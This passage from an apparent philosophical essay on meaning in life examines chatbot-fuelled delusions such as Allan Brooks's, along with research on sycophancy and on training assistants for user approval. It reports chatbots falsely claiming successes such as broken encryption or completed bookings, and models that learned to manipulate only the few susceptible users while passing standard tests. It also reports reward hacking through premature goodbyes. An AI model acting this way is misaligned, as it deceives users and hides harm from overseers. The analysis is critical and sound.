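Joan's case is plausible because, as Denovan and colleagues point out, some suspicions of secret wrongdoing have proved correct. In the Watergate affair, the Nixon administration conspired to sabotage its opponents and obstruct justice. From 1953 to 1973, the CIA ran MKUltra, a secret programme of illegal mind-control experiments on people who had not consented. In Britain, senior government figures held parties during the Covid lockdowns and then denied it. Denovan and colleagues add that most conspiracy theories are groundless.

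A questionnaire on conspiracy belief is therefore an unreliable measure of whether someone is mistaken. An American who thought in 1960 that the CIA was drugging people without their knowledge would have been right, and might well have agreed that official accounts often hide the truth. Someone who thought that lizards ran the CIA might well have agreed too. The German questions are better in this respect because they ask about particular claims, which researchers can check individually, although this may take years if the people involved have hidden the evidence.

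## Chatbot users who came to believe they had a great discovery or mission

Several people have shared transcripts of long conversations in which a chatbot encouraged them to think they had made a great discovery or had a special mission. Unlike a survey of people who believe conspiracy theories, these transcripts record each step by which a belief formed. None of these people seems to have filled in a meaning questionnaire at the time, but the transcripts show what they believed, what they did about it and often how they felt, without relying on their memories.

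### A recruiter's theory of numbers

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a recruiter and divorced father of three who lived near Toronto. In August 2025 two New York Times reporters published an analysis of more than 3,000 pages of his conversation with ChatGPT. The analysis also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds dates and later events.

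On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He then remarked that mathematics seemed to be a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, read the transcript and considers this the turning point. Until then the answers had been fairly straightforward and accurate, but now they became flattering. When Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time, ChatGPT called the idea revolutionary. That night Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

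Over the next few days, ChatGPT named the theory chronoarithmics and wrote programs to test it. When the programs made little progress, ChatGPT reported successes that had not happened, including breaking the encryption that protects payments and private communications. Such a break would have endangered banks and governments, so Brooks now believed he had to warn them. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies, using documents that ChatGPT had prepared. Only one expert replied. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

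Brooks had told ChatGPT that he always felt destined for something greater, and now he felt special. He thought he was going to solve all the world's problems. He was also frightened and checked the street through his curtains before going out. He once wrote that he needed human help and had lost his mind. He spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, ate little and slept badly, and his youngest son told him in tears that he hated pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

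By 24 May, Brooks also believed he had decoded a message from aliens, and he was troubled that not even junior researchers answered his emails about it. He described his theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, as a hypothetical case, and Gemini put the chance that it was right at close to zero. For half an hour he copied each chatbot's answers to the other, until ChatGPT answered that the results were false. Brooks called learning this "totally devastating".

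Milton adds that Brooks had consulted Gemini about a week earlier, with more leading questions. Gemini had replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern-day Einstein. The mathematician Terence Tao later examined the formulas for the New York Times and was not persuaded, saying they blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

### The same man's two missions

In mid-May, Brooks might have scored high on all three facets of felt meaning. His theory seemed to explain everything from encryption to dolphins, he had an urgent task, and he thought humanity depended on him. Nobody measured his score, and fear and exhaustion might have lowered it.

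The transcript does show that his mission depended on a factual belief, because he kept asking whether the theory was true and gave it up when he learned it was false. He wanted to protect people, but the danger did not exist, so he was mistaken by his own standard, like the woman in Wolf's example whose lover deceives her.

Brooks then found another mission, helping to build an online community for the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots. At the end of 2025 he left his job to work for the group full time, and by January he was overseeing more than 200 people. He felt as though he were rescuing survivors from a burning building.

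He might have rated his life as equally meaningful in both periods, but he was only helping people who needed it during the second. Metz could add that the false discovery gained some meaning afterwards because it led to this work.

Brooks is suing OpenAI, so he now has a reason to stress the harm ChatGPT did and play down other causes. This affects his recollections more than the transcript, which he produced before he thought of suing.

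### A spark bearer and a rescuer

Travis Tanner, a car mechanic in Idaho, at first used ChatGPT to communicate with Spanish-speaking colleagues. One night in late April 2025, he discussed religion with it. CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT called him a "spark bearer" who was ready to guide others. He came to believe in God and in a mission to awaken other people.

Tanner said he was calmer, less angry and a more patient father. His wife, Kay, said it had become hard to get his attention when she was putting the children to bed, which they used to do together. She feared for their marriage. She also said ChatGPT had told him that the couple had been together 11 times in previous lives.

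Tanner's case is harder to judge than Brooks's. ChatGPT had no way of knowing about previous lives, but Tanner could reasonably point out that many people believe in God. The value of awakening others, like the value of a life of prayer, depends partly on whether the religion is true, but his patience with his children is valuable either way.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man in New York State, who gave his middle name, James, became convinced after long philosophical conversations that ChatGPT was alive and that he had to free it. His mission depended more clearly on a question of fact, because if ChatGPT was not sentient, there was nobody to rescue, however generous his motives were.

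### People who reported harm

Other users have had experiences like Brooks's. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people, most of whom said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to sort the 391,562 messages by content. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and conversations tended to go on longer after such messages. That could be because praise keeps people talking, or because chatbots give more praise to users who are already absorbed.

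*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports that the Human Line Project had collected, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusional beliefs. Of these, 58 included grandiose beliefs, 18 had religious themes and 16 concerned a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. The chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102.

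Neither collection can show how common such cases are, because people volunteered their stories after deciding that something had gone wrong. Someone who still believes in his mission would not report himself as a victim. Morrin and colleagues found that relatives and friends mentioned a loss of insight much more often than the people affected did. Such collections therefore probably miss many people whose felt meaning is high but misplaced.

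The reports also do not show that chatbots caused the delusions. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. Tom Millar, a former prison officer in Ontario, already had post-traumatic stress disorder when ChatGPT praised his theory of the Big Bang. Millar later applied to become pope, according to Milton. Among the cases in news reports, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists one person with bipolar disorder, but also people with no known psychiatric history.

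Experts disagree even about Brooks, who had no such history. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of his conversation and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant. A therapist who began treating him in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If Vasan is right, mania may be why he spent so long with the chatbot. But mania does not explain why ChatGPT reported that it had broken encryption, and Brooks relied on such reports when he decided to warn the authorities.

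### Rates in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on how often chatbots distort what people believe. The researchers, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, sampled 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version then rated the rest for three kinds of risk, on a scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

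The researchers distinguished the *potential* for harm from signs in the conversation that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. The table combines their figures with two from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research:

| Risk | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user forms false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
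| The user hands over moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| The user hands over important personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations in which the potential was only moderate, so it is not a fraction of the column before it.

Some of the severe cases closely resemble Tanner's. In one group of conversations, users said they were prophets, chosen ones or God, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. The researchers give no separate rate for users who believed they had a mission, but such beliefs must be rarer than the first row suggests, because the most common false beliefs were about what another person was thinking or feeling.

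The figures also count conversations, not people. The researchers looked at each conversation on its own, so they could not follow someone like Brooks over several weeks or learn what users did afterwards. They think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

To see how users rated such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When users showed signs of having acted against their own values, the share was well below average, probably because many already regretted it. But when users had adopted a false belief, the share was still above average.

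People who believe something false usually don't know it, so they have no reason to complain. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. Users who gave a thumbs-up were not rating their lives, and the researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a more honest answer. But the ratings reflected users' satisfaction and not whether their beliefs were true, and a sincere report of meaning can fail in the same way.

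### Telling users what they want to hear

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. Sharma and colleagues found that it was the most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs. Claude rarely invented false information. More often, users suggested something, Claude confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation.

Training a chatbot on users' approval can make it sycophantic, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explains that an update released on 25 April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.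 The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's checks before release had not prevented this. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and most of the automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. It began to withdraw the update three days after release.

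The update may have affected Tanner, whose conversations changed in late April, but Brooks first asked about pi a week after OpenAI restored the earlier version. That version could evidently be extremely flattering too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, used the company's own tools to analyze one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and told him he was special in 91%.

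The length of the conversation probably mattered as well. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in a scene. The New York Times reporters tested this by giving parts of Brooks's conversation to Gemini and Claude and asking each to write the next reply. Both agreed that he had made breakthroughs, as ChatGPT had. Gemini rejected the theory only when Brooks presented it in a new conversation.

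The training signals OpenAI describes include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI did not train the April model to make people's lives feel meaningful, and there is no sign that any company trained the chatbots in these cases on a score for meaning. The users' sense of mission seems to have been a side effect of giving them answers they liked.

### Newer models

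*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used, with its successor, GPT-5. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas for 20 exchanges, and research assistants graded each reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much sycophancy and other harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still flattered the user and seldom disagreed. The researchers also got opposite results when they tested nominally the same model two months apart, so such findings can go out of date quickly.

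Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user argued with it. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and less often on other subjects too.

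Anthropic graded its own models, and Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. The 38% figure, however, is unflattering. The results show that training can reduce sycophancy but not how much remains in current models, because both companies have released newer ones since these tests.

### Help with real aims

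Most conversations with chatbots are nothing like Brooks's. Anthropic's researchers said in *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* that Claude's influence on people's personal lives was helpful in the vast majority of cases. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users closely and concluded in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that people use chatbots in ways they think give them more control over their lives. This finding is about how people see their own use, so it has the same limits as other self-reports.

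Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial that provides stronger evidence. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. The trial measured symptoms, not what the participants did with their lives. But depression can stop people from caring about anything, and on Wolf's theory someone who recovers the ability to love worthwhile things has regained something a meaningful life requires.

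Chatbots have also helped people make the kind of discovery that Brooks only imagined. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who discovered and proved new results with AI, some through long conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem that had defeated several groups of researchers, and that one of the company's models quickly worked through it.

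These scientists' experience shows that a chatbot user who says he has made a great discovery may be right. It does not show that chatbots help people find worthwhile aims, because the scientists already had them. Strominger could check the model's reasoning himself, whereas Brooks could not follow the code he was running and had to ask ChatGPT whether it worked. Both men could have felt equally excited and sure that their work was important, so a researcher would have to check the mathematics to tell their cases apart.

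## What an AI system trained to raise reported meaning would do

No company trained ChatGPT to give Allan Brooks a sense of mission. Suppose a company now trains an assistant for something close to that purpose. Every evening, users rate from 0 to 10 how meaningful their lives are, and training makes the assistant more likely to repeat whatever it did before their ratings rose. The argument that this would go wrong has four premises:

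1. The assistant can raise a user's rating without making the user's life more worthwhile.
2. This is often quicker or easier than helping the user to do something worthwhile.
3. If training rewards higher ratings strongly enough, the assistant will come to use the easier methods.
4. Users cannot tell the difference, so their ratings will not correct it.

If all four are true, many users will sincerely report more meaning even though their lives are no more worthwhile than before. This is a failure only if worth is part of what makes a life meaningful, which subjectivists deny.

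### A model with ten hours

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that last assumption. Peter rates the meaning of his life at 4, and the worth of what he does is also 4 on the same scale. He has ten free hours. He can spend each one either listening to the assistant tell him how much his life matters or clearing an overgrown footpath that his neighbours need. An hour of reassurance adds 0.3 to his rating and nothing to worth. An hour on the footpath adds 0.1 to his rating and 0.3 to worth. If he spends *x* hours on the footpath and the rest on reassurance, he ends with:

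rating = 4 + 0.1*x* + 0.3(10 − *x*) = 7 − 0.2*x*

worth = 4 + 0.3*x*

Each hour on the footpath leaves his rating 0.2 lower than an hour of reassurance would, so an assistant that maximizes the rating will steer all ten hours into reassurance.

The footpath raises both numbers, so a survey might well find that people who do more worthwhile things also give higher ratings. Even with that correlation, the assistant would choose the footpath for Peter only if an hour there raised his rating more than an hour of reassurance did.

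How meaningful Peter's life is at the two extremes depends on the theory. On the simplest subjectivism, his life has as much meaning as he sincerely reports. On a hybrid theory, its meaning can be calculated as the lower of the two numbers, since a low score on either limits the meaning he has. On an additive theory, it can be calculated as their average.

| Theory | All reassurance (rating 7, worth 4) | All footpath (rating 5, worth 7) |
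|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivist: the rating | 7 | 5 |
| Hybrid: the lower number | 4 | 5 |
| Additive: the average | 5.5 | 6 |
| Purely objective: the worth | 4 | 7 |

Only the simple subjectivist prefers reassurance, but two of the other rankings can change. The additive ranking depends on the weights. If the rating has weight *w* and worth has weight 1 − *w*, reassurance scores 4 + 3*w* and the footpath scores 7 − 2*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.6, so anyone who gives the rating more than 60% of the weight should also prefer reassurance.

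The hybrid result depends on where Peter starts. If the worth of what he does were already 6, reassurance would leave him with 7 and 6, and the footpath would leave him with 5 and 9. Reassurance would then do better, because its lower number is 6 and the footpath's is 5. George Bailey was in roughly this position on the bridge, so the angel was right to show him his life instead of finding him another good cause.

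Even from the original starting point, the best plan under the hybrid theory is six hours on the footpath and four of reassurance, rather than all ten on the footpath. This brings both numbers to 5.8. A hybrid theorist can therefore welcome some reassurance, but the assistant would give too much, continuing long after Peter's rating had passed the worth of what he does.

### How long reassurance works

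Good evidence supports the first premise. Students who spent a few minutes imagining that they had rescued a child rated their own lives as more meaningful, and Brooks apparently felt important for weeks because he wrongly believed he had made a discovery. But the laboratory effects were mostly small and brief. This matters for the second premise, because a method that wears off quickly may take a lot of effort to keep up.

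In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested something like reassurance. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

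The friendlier versions put people in a better mood, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage shrank over the month. People found them 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, or to one of loneliness and social connection. But people had become more attached to them, and sadder when the conversations ended.

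This counts against the idea that any friendly chatbot can easily raise how people rate their lives, but the evidence is indirect because Kirk and colleagues did not ask about meaning or train the model to raise anyone's score. A system that could try thousands of approaches and keep the successful ones might find something that works better than general friendliness.

The result also depends on when the company asks Peter for his rating. In the model, reassurance loses its advantage if more than two-thirds of its effect has worn off by then, provided that the effect of the footpath lasts. Ratings collected every evening would favour reassurance, but those collected a month after the last conversation might favour the footpath, unless the assistant had given Peter a belief about himself that lasted as long as Brooks's did.

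For some people, the worthwhile way to raise reported meaning is also the quick way. A lonely man, for example, may rate his life as more meaningful after an hour with a neighbour than after an evening of praise. The second premise is plausible for many users, particularly those whose problems are hard to solve, but nobody has measured how many.

### Training on approval

The experiments closest to the imagined assistant used models trained to win users' approval rather than to raise ratings of meaning. They can show whether a model learns to raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, but not whether this would happen with ratings of meaning.

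In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds, in which users talked about a personal problem as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to do something harmful, or asked about politics.

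The model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first but changed within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When the booking software failed, the model told users it had made the booking. It left out the drawbacks of harmful actions and agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user was willing to reward such replies. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users would reward them. The model learned to recognize those users from how the text described them. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language showed no difference between this model and the original.

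Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. In another attempt, a second model removed harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false claims that bookings had succeeded, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

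The researchers designed some of the users to reward bad treatment, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would, only that a few can be enough for training to produce it. If 2% of the imagined company's users would give their lives a 10 after hearing that they had been chosen to save humanity, training could produce an assistant that tells only those users they had been chosen. An average over all users would hardly reveal this.

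Meta has tested a milder version of this training on real people, as Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and then used its predictions, together with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of the chatbot. The versions differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. Each then answered at least a million real prompts:

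| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are the clearest example of an easy method. Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The chatbot then began ending conversations before users had finished, and it answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

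Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet training harder for hearts made the chatbot less helpful. They attribute this partly to competition, since effort put into one goal is not available for another. Whatever the cause, the situation is the same as Peter's, where two things are positively related but raising one does not raise the other. The middle version is more encouraging. It gained a third as many extra hearts as the strongest version but lost only a quarter as much helpfulness, and the researchers saw none of the strongest version's repetitive goodbyes.

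### How strong the pressure is

Other findings suggest that flattery does not always earn human approval. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of how models exploit their training, sycophancy grows during training on human feedback because models learn which signs of agreement earn a high score. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

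The results depended heavily on where the choices came from. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, voters on a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to represent people with varied values from five countries, people slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. A company could therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by choosing more carefully whom it asks and what it asks them.

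Besides studying real conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind companies use in training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it up to 32 possible replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful influence, and had it pick the best. Its picks were about as likely to be harmful as a reply chosen at random. The scoring model did not prevent harmful influence, but selecting replies by raw approval might have increased it.

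The third premise is therefore well supported for a system trained on a single rating, but less so for one that must also pass strong independent tests of honesty and usefulness. At least one commercial chatbot team has drawn a similar conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the team stopped using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct target, partly because people tend to give them at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, but kept them as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

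An assistant trained to raise reported meaning would probably also know a lot about each user, which could make it more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, showing a model a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Whether users would notice

Users could correct the assistant by reporting less meaning in their lives if they noticed that it was only flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two relevant experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People whose chatbot took their side became 62% surer that they had been right in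 the imagined dispute, and 25% surer in the real one, than people whose chatbot did not. They were also less willing to apologize or put things right, by 28% and 10% respectively.

People rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering chatbot more. They were as likely to call it objective or fair as other participants were to describe the critical chatbot that way.

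The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery. In the live conversations, the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat users' behaviour as unjustified, so some of the difference must come from its criticism. Still, people found both chatbots equally objective, even though each one's verdict was set before the conversation began.

In the model, an hour of reassurance leaves the worth of Peter's life unchanged, but these results suggest that it can do harm. If the assistant persuades him that he was right to quarrel with his brother, he may never repair a relationship that was worth more than the footpath.

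The fourth premise is false for some users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that ChatGPT was flattering them and then used it only for practical tasks. But the argument does not need the premise to be true of everyone, because the experiment with the 2% suggests that a trained system can leave wary users alone and try to influence the others. Flattery is also easier to notice than a lack of worth. The woman who treats the sick with leeches could recognize every compliment as flattery and still not know that her patients would do better without her.

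### When AI does the worthwhile part

An assistant could also preserve a person's feeling of meaning while removing the contribution it was based on. Suppose Peter spends his ten hours on the footpath watching a robot clear it. He enjoys being outdoors and feels part of the effort, so his rating still rises to 5. The neighbours get their path, but Peter has contributed nothing, so the worth of what he does stays at 4.

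In an interview with Big Think, the philosopher Sven Nyholm describes how a Google DeepMind employee placed the stones for the program AlphaGo when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The task took no skill at Go, and nobody considers the employee the champion. Nyholm thinks AI may leave more and more people in that position, with good results that they did not achieve themselves. He calls this an *achievement gap*. He also distinguishes the value of a finished result, such as a poem, from the value of the process of writing it, and thinks AI threatens the second more.

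People in this position sometimes know exactly what they did and did not do. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a prize in a Sony photography competition with an image he had produced with AI, then declined the prize and revealed how he had made the image. It is easier to lose track when the change is gradual, as when a writer accepts a few suggested phrases one year and whole paragraphs the next.

*The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, a post by the philosopher Markus Rüther on the Blog of the APA, makes a more general version of the argument: some tasks give people's lives meaning, AI takes over those tasks, and people therefore lose opportunities for meaning. Rüther suggests that whole areas of meaningful activity could disappear before anyone notices. How serious a particular loss is depends on which task AI has taken over, what sort of value it had, how much of it people still control, how many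 people are affected and what they gain in exchange.

Suppose AI now plans the evening-class teacher's lessons, marks the work and answers most of her students' questions. She still welcomes the class, the students still thank her, and she feels as useful as before. On Metz's theory, teaching now adds much less meaning to her life because she uses her reason less. On Smuts's theory, it adds less because she causes less of the good. Her rating of her life's meaning would show neither change. But if her students now learn to read in half the time, it would be hard to justify going back to the old lessons just to make her life more meaningful.

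Nyholm agrees that AI can add meaning if it takes over meaningless tasks. Other philosophers go further and welcome the end of paid work. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, quotes John Danaher's argument that hobbies and voluntary work can give people excellence, community and a chance to contribute, often under better conditions than a job does.

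Scripter replies that meaning does not transfer so easily between activities. He defends a *thick* subjectivism, the view that activities give a life meaning partly because of the history that has formed the person and their projects. A translator who has spent thirty years bringing one country's novels to readers in another may take up pottery and enjoy it. Pottery might be the better activity in some respects, but it would not continue what she had been doing, and her friends, her reputation and her idea of herself may have grown out of translating. Scripter thinks that some losses of this kind cannot be made up elsewhere.

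This is an important addition to the argument because it gives even a subjectivist something to regret. It also differs from Rüther's worry, since the translator would probably feel her loss and rate her life lower. An assistant trained to raise that rating would learn to remove the feeling. It could do so by helping her find readers for a translation that only she could write, which would be a real service to her. But it could also merely talk her out of her grief, in which case the rating would recover and no longer reflect the loss.

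Hobbies and voluntary work might not always be alternatives. According to Scripter, both Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) and Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) consider whether people could still live meaningfully if AI made many activities besides paid work unnecessary. Stevenson's theory gives the gloomiest answer, because a person can hardly add meaning by benefiting others if machines have already met everyone's needs. Wolf's theory leaves more room for meaning. She counts the cello and friendship as worthy of love, and neither becomes pointless because a machine plays better or is easier to talk to.

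### Has anyone lost anything?

On a view like Hauskeller's, Peter gained from his ten hours of reassurance if his life now feels more meaningful to him.

Most subjectivists cannot answer so quickly. Suppose meaning depends on reaching one's goals. If the assistant raised Peter's rating by falsely telling him that he had reached his, Peter is in Onoda's position. On Frankfurt's theory, reassurance adds no meaning to Peter's life unless it changes what he loves or what he does about it.

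But an assistant might change what Peter loves. It could gradually turn his interest from the footpath, which is slow and muddy work, to a daily word game that it can always arrange for him to win. If Peter accepted his new devotion to the game, that devotion would be a real source of meaning on Frankfurt's theory, just as the injected love of stones is for Sisyphus. A subjectivist who dislikes this result must add a condition on how people come to care about things.

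Woodard's doubts about the value of meaning lead to a different reply. He finds it hard to show both that meaning is good for its own sake and that it is distinct from other such goods. If the least meaning a life can have is none, then meaning is unlike suffering or injustice, which can always get worse. It looks more like mattering, which is not itself a kind of value. If there is anti-meaning, then meaning behaves like other values, but the examples of anti-meaning seem explicable without it. Blowing up the Sphinx for fun is bad because it is immoral and destroys something beautiful, and "negative meaning" adds nothing to that explanation.

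Woodard suggests that meaning may be valuable only for its effects. He expects that meaningful activities will usually *seem* meaningful to the people doing them, and that sense of meaning motivates people, makes hard work satisfying and helps them see their lives as a whole. People can still be wrong about whether an activity is meaningful, much as someone can fail to see that a joke is funny.

Woodard does not discuss AI, but if meaning is good only because it produces a sense of meaning, as he suggests, then an assistant that produced the sense directly would provide the same benefit with less trouble. The loss of meaning would not itself be bad, though there might be other losses, since the footpath would stay blocked and Peter's quarrel with his brother would continue. Someone who accepts Woodard's suggestion can still object to the assistant because of these losses, but has no separate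 complaint on Peter's behalf if he is happy and nobody else is worse off.

Woodard tests the suggestion with two torturers who commit the same acts. Eugene follows orders. Frederick can bring himself to torture only because it is part of his long and demanding study of the methods of the Spanish Inquisition. Woodard assumes that this makes Frederick's torturing more meaningful than Eugene's, but finds it hard to believe that it makes the torturing better in any way. Wolf would reject the assumption, because the project is wholly bad. But whether or not the torturing is meaningful, a sense of meaning made Frederick do things he would otherwise not have done, so an assistant that strengthened that sense in everybody would also strengthen it in people like him.

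### Second thoughts

A more practical reply is that people do not keep every opinion they report. Brooks gave up his theory as soon as ChatGPT admitted that its results were false. In the conversations with Claude, many people who sent messages it had written for them soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Kirk and colleagues found that people slowly warmed to the less friendly versions of their chatbot, so first impressions overstated how much they would like the friendly ones in the long run.

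The company could use this by asking for ratings after users have seen how things turned out. It could also track several outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting a range of user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see when a model is exploiting one of them.

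Later ratings would probably be better, but they depend on people finding out what they got wrong. The users who regretted a message had seen how the other person reacted, while most of those who had acted on a false belief went on believing it. An assistant trained on ratings from a year later would also get high ratings if it kept users from discovering anything that would lower them. Nobody knows how likely this is. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than short conversations had, though they thought better methods might change this.

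### Whose idea of worth?

The company could instead train the assistant to raise worth as well as the rating. It would then have to decide what is worthwhile, and the assistant might push people to give up crosswords for charity work. Many users would reasonably resent this. Wolf thinks that nobody in particular has the authority to say which lives are worthwhile, and a company that sells an assistant to millions of people doesn't seem to be an exception. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI system risks disempowering users when it replaces their judgments with its own, even if the intentions are good.

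Good intentions would be a weak safeguard. Williams and colleagues had some of the models they trained write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and sometimes recommended deceiving the user for the same purpose. This text may not show how a model arrives at its replies, but it shows that a model can easily express concern for a person's welfare while giving a manipulative answer.

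An assistant trained only on ratings also favors one view of what is worthwhile. It steers Peter from clearing the footpath to sitting on the sofa without asking him, because its training rewards a higher rating and ignores everything else he cares about. If he wanted a clear path more than a pleasant evening, the assistant has overridden his values, just as a moralizing assistant would.

Much of the danger could be avoided without ranking anyone's pursuits. The assistant could avoid telling users falsehoods and say when it does not know whether a discovery is real. It could ask Peter what he hopes to have done by the end of the month and remind him of his answer. It could tell the teacher how much of the students' progress came from her and how much from the software. These steps would help most with errors that people would themselves recognize as errors. They would do little for someone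 who knows all the facts and is content to spend ten hours a day on a word game. If Wolf is right, that person is missing something, but it would be hard to defend an assistant that pressed the point after the person had heard it once.
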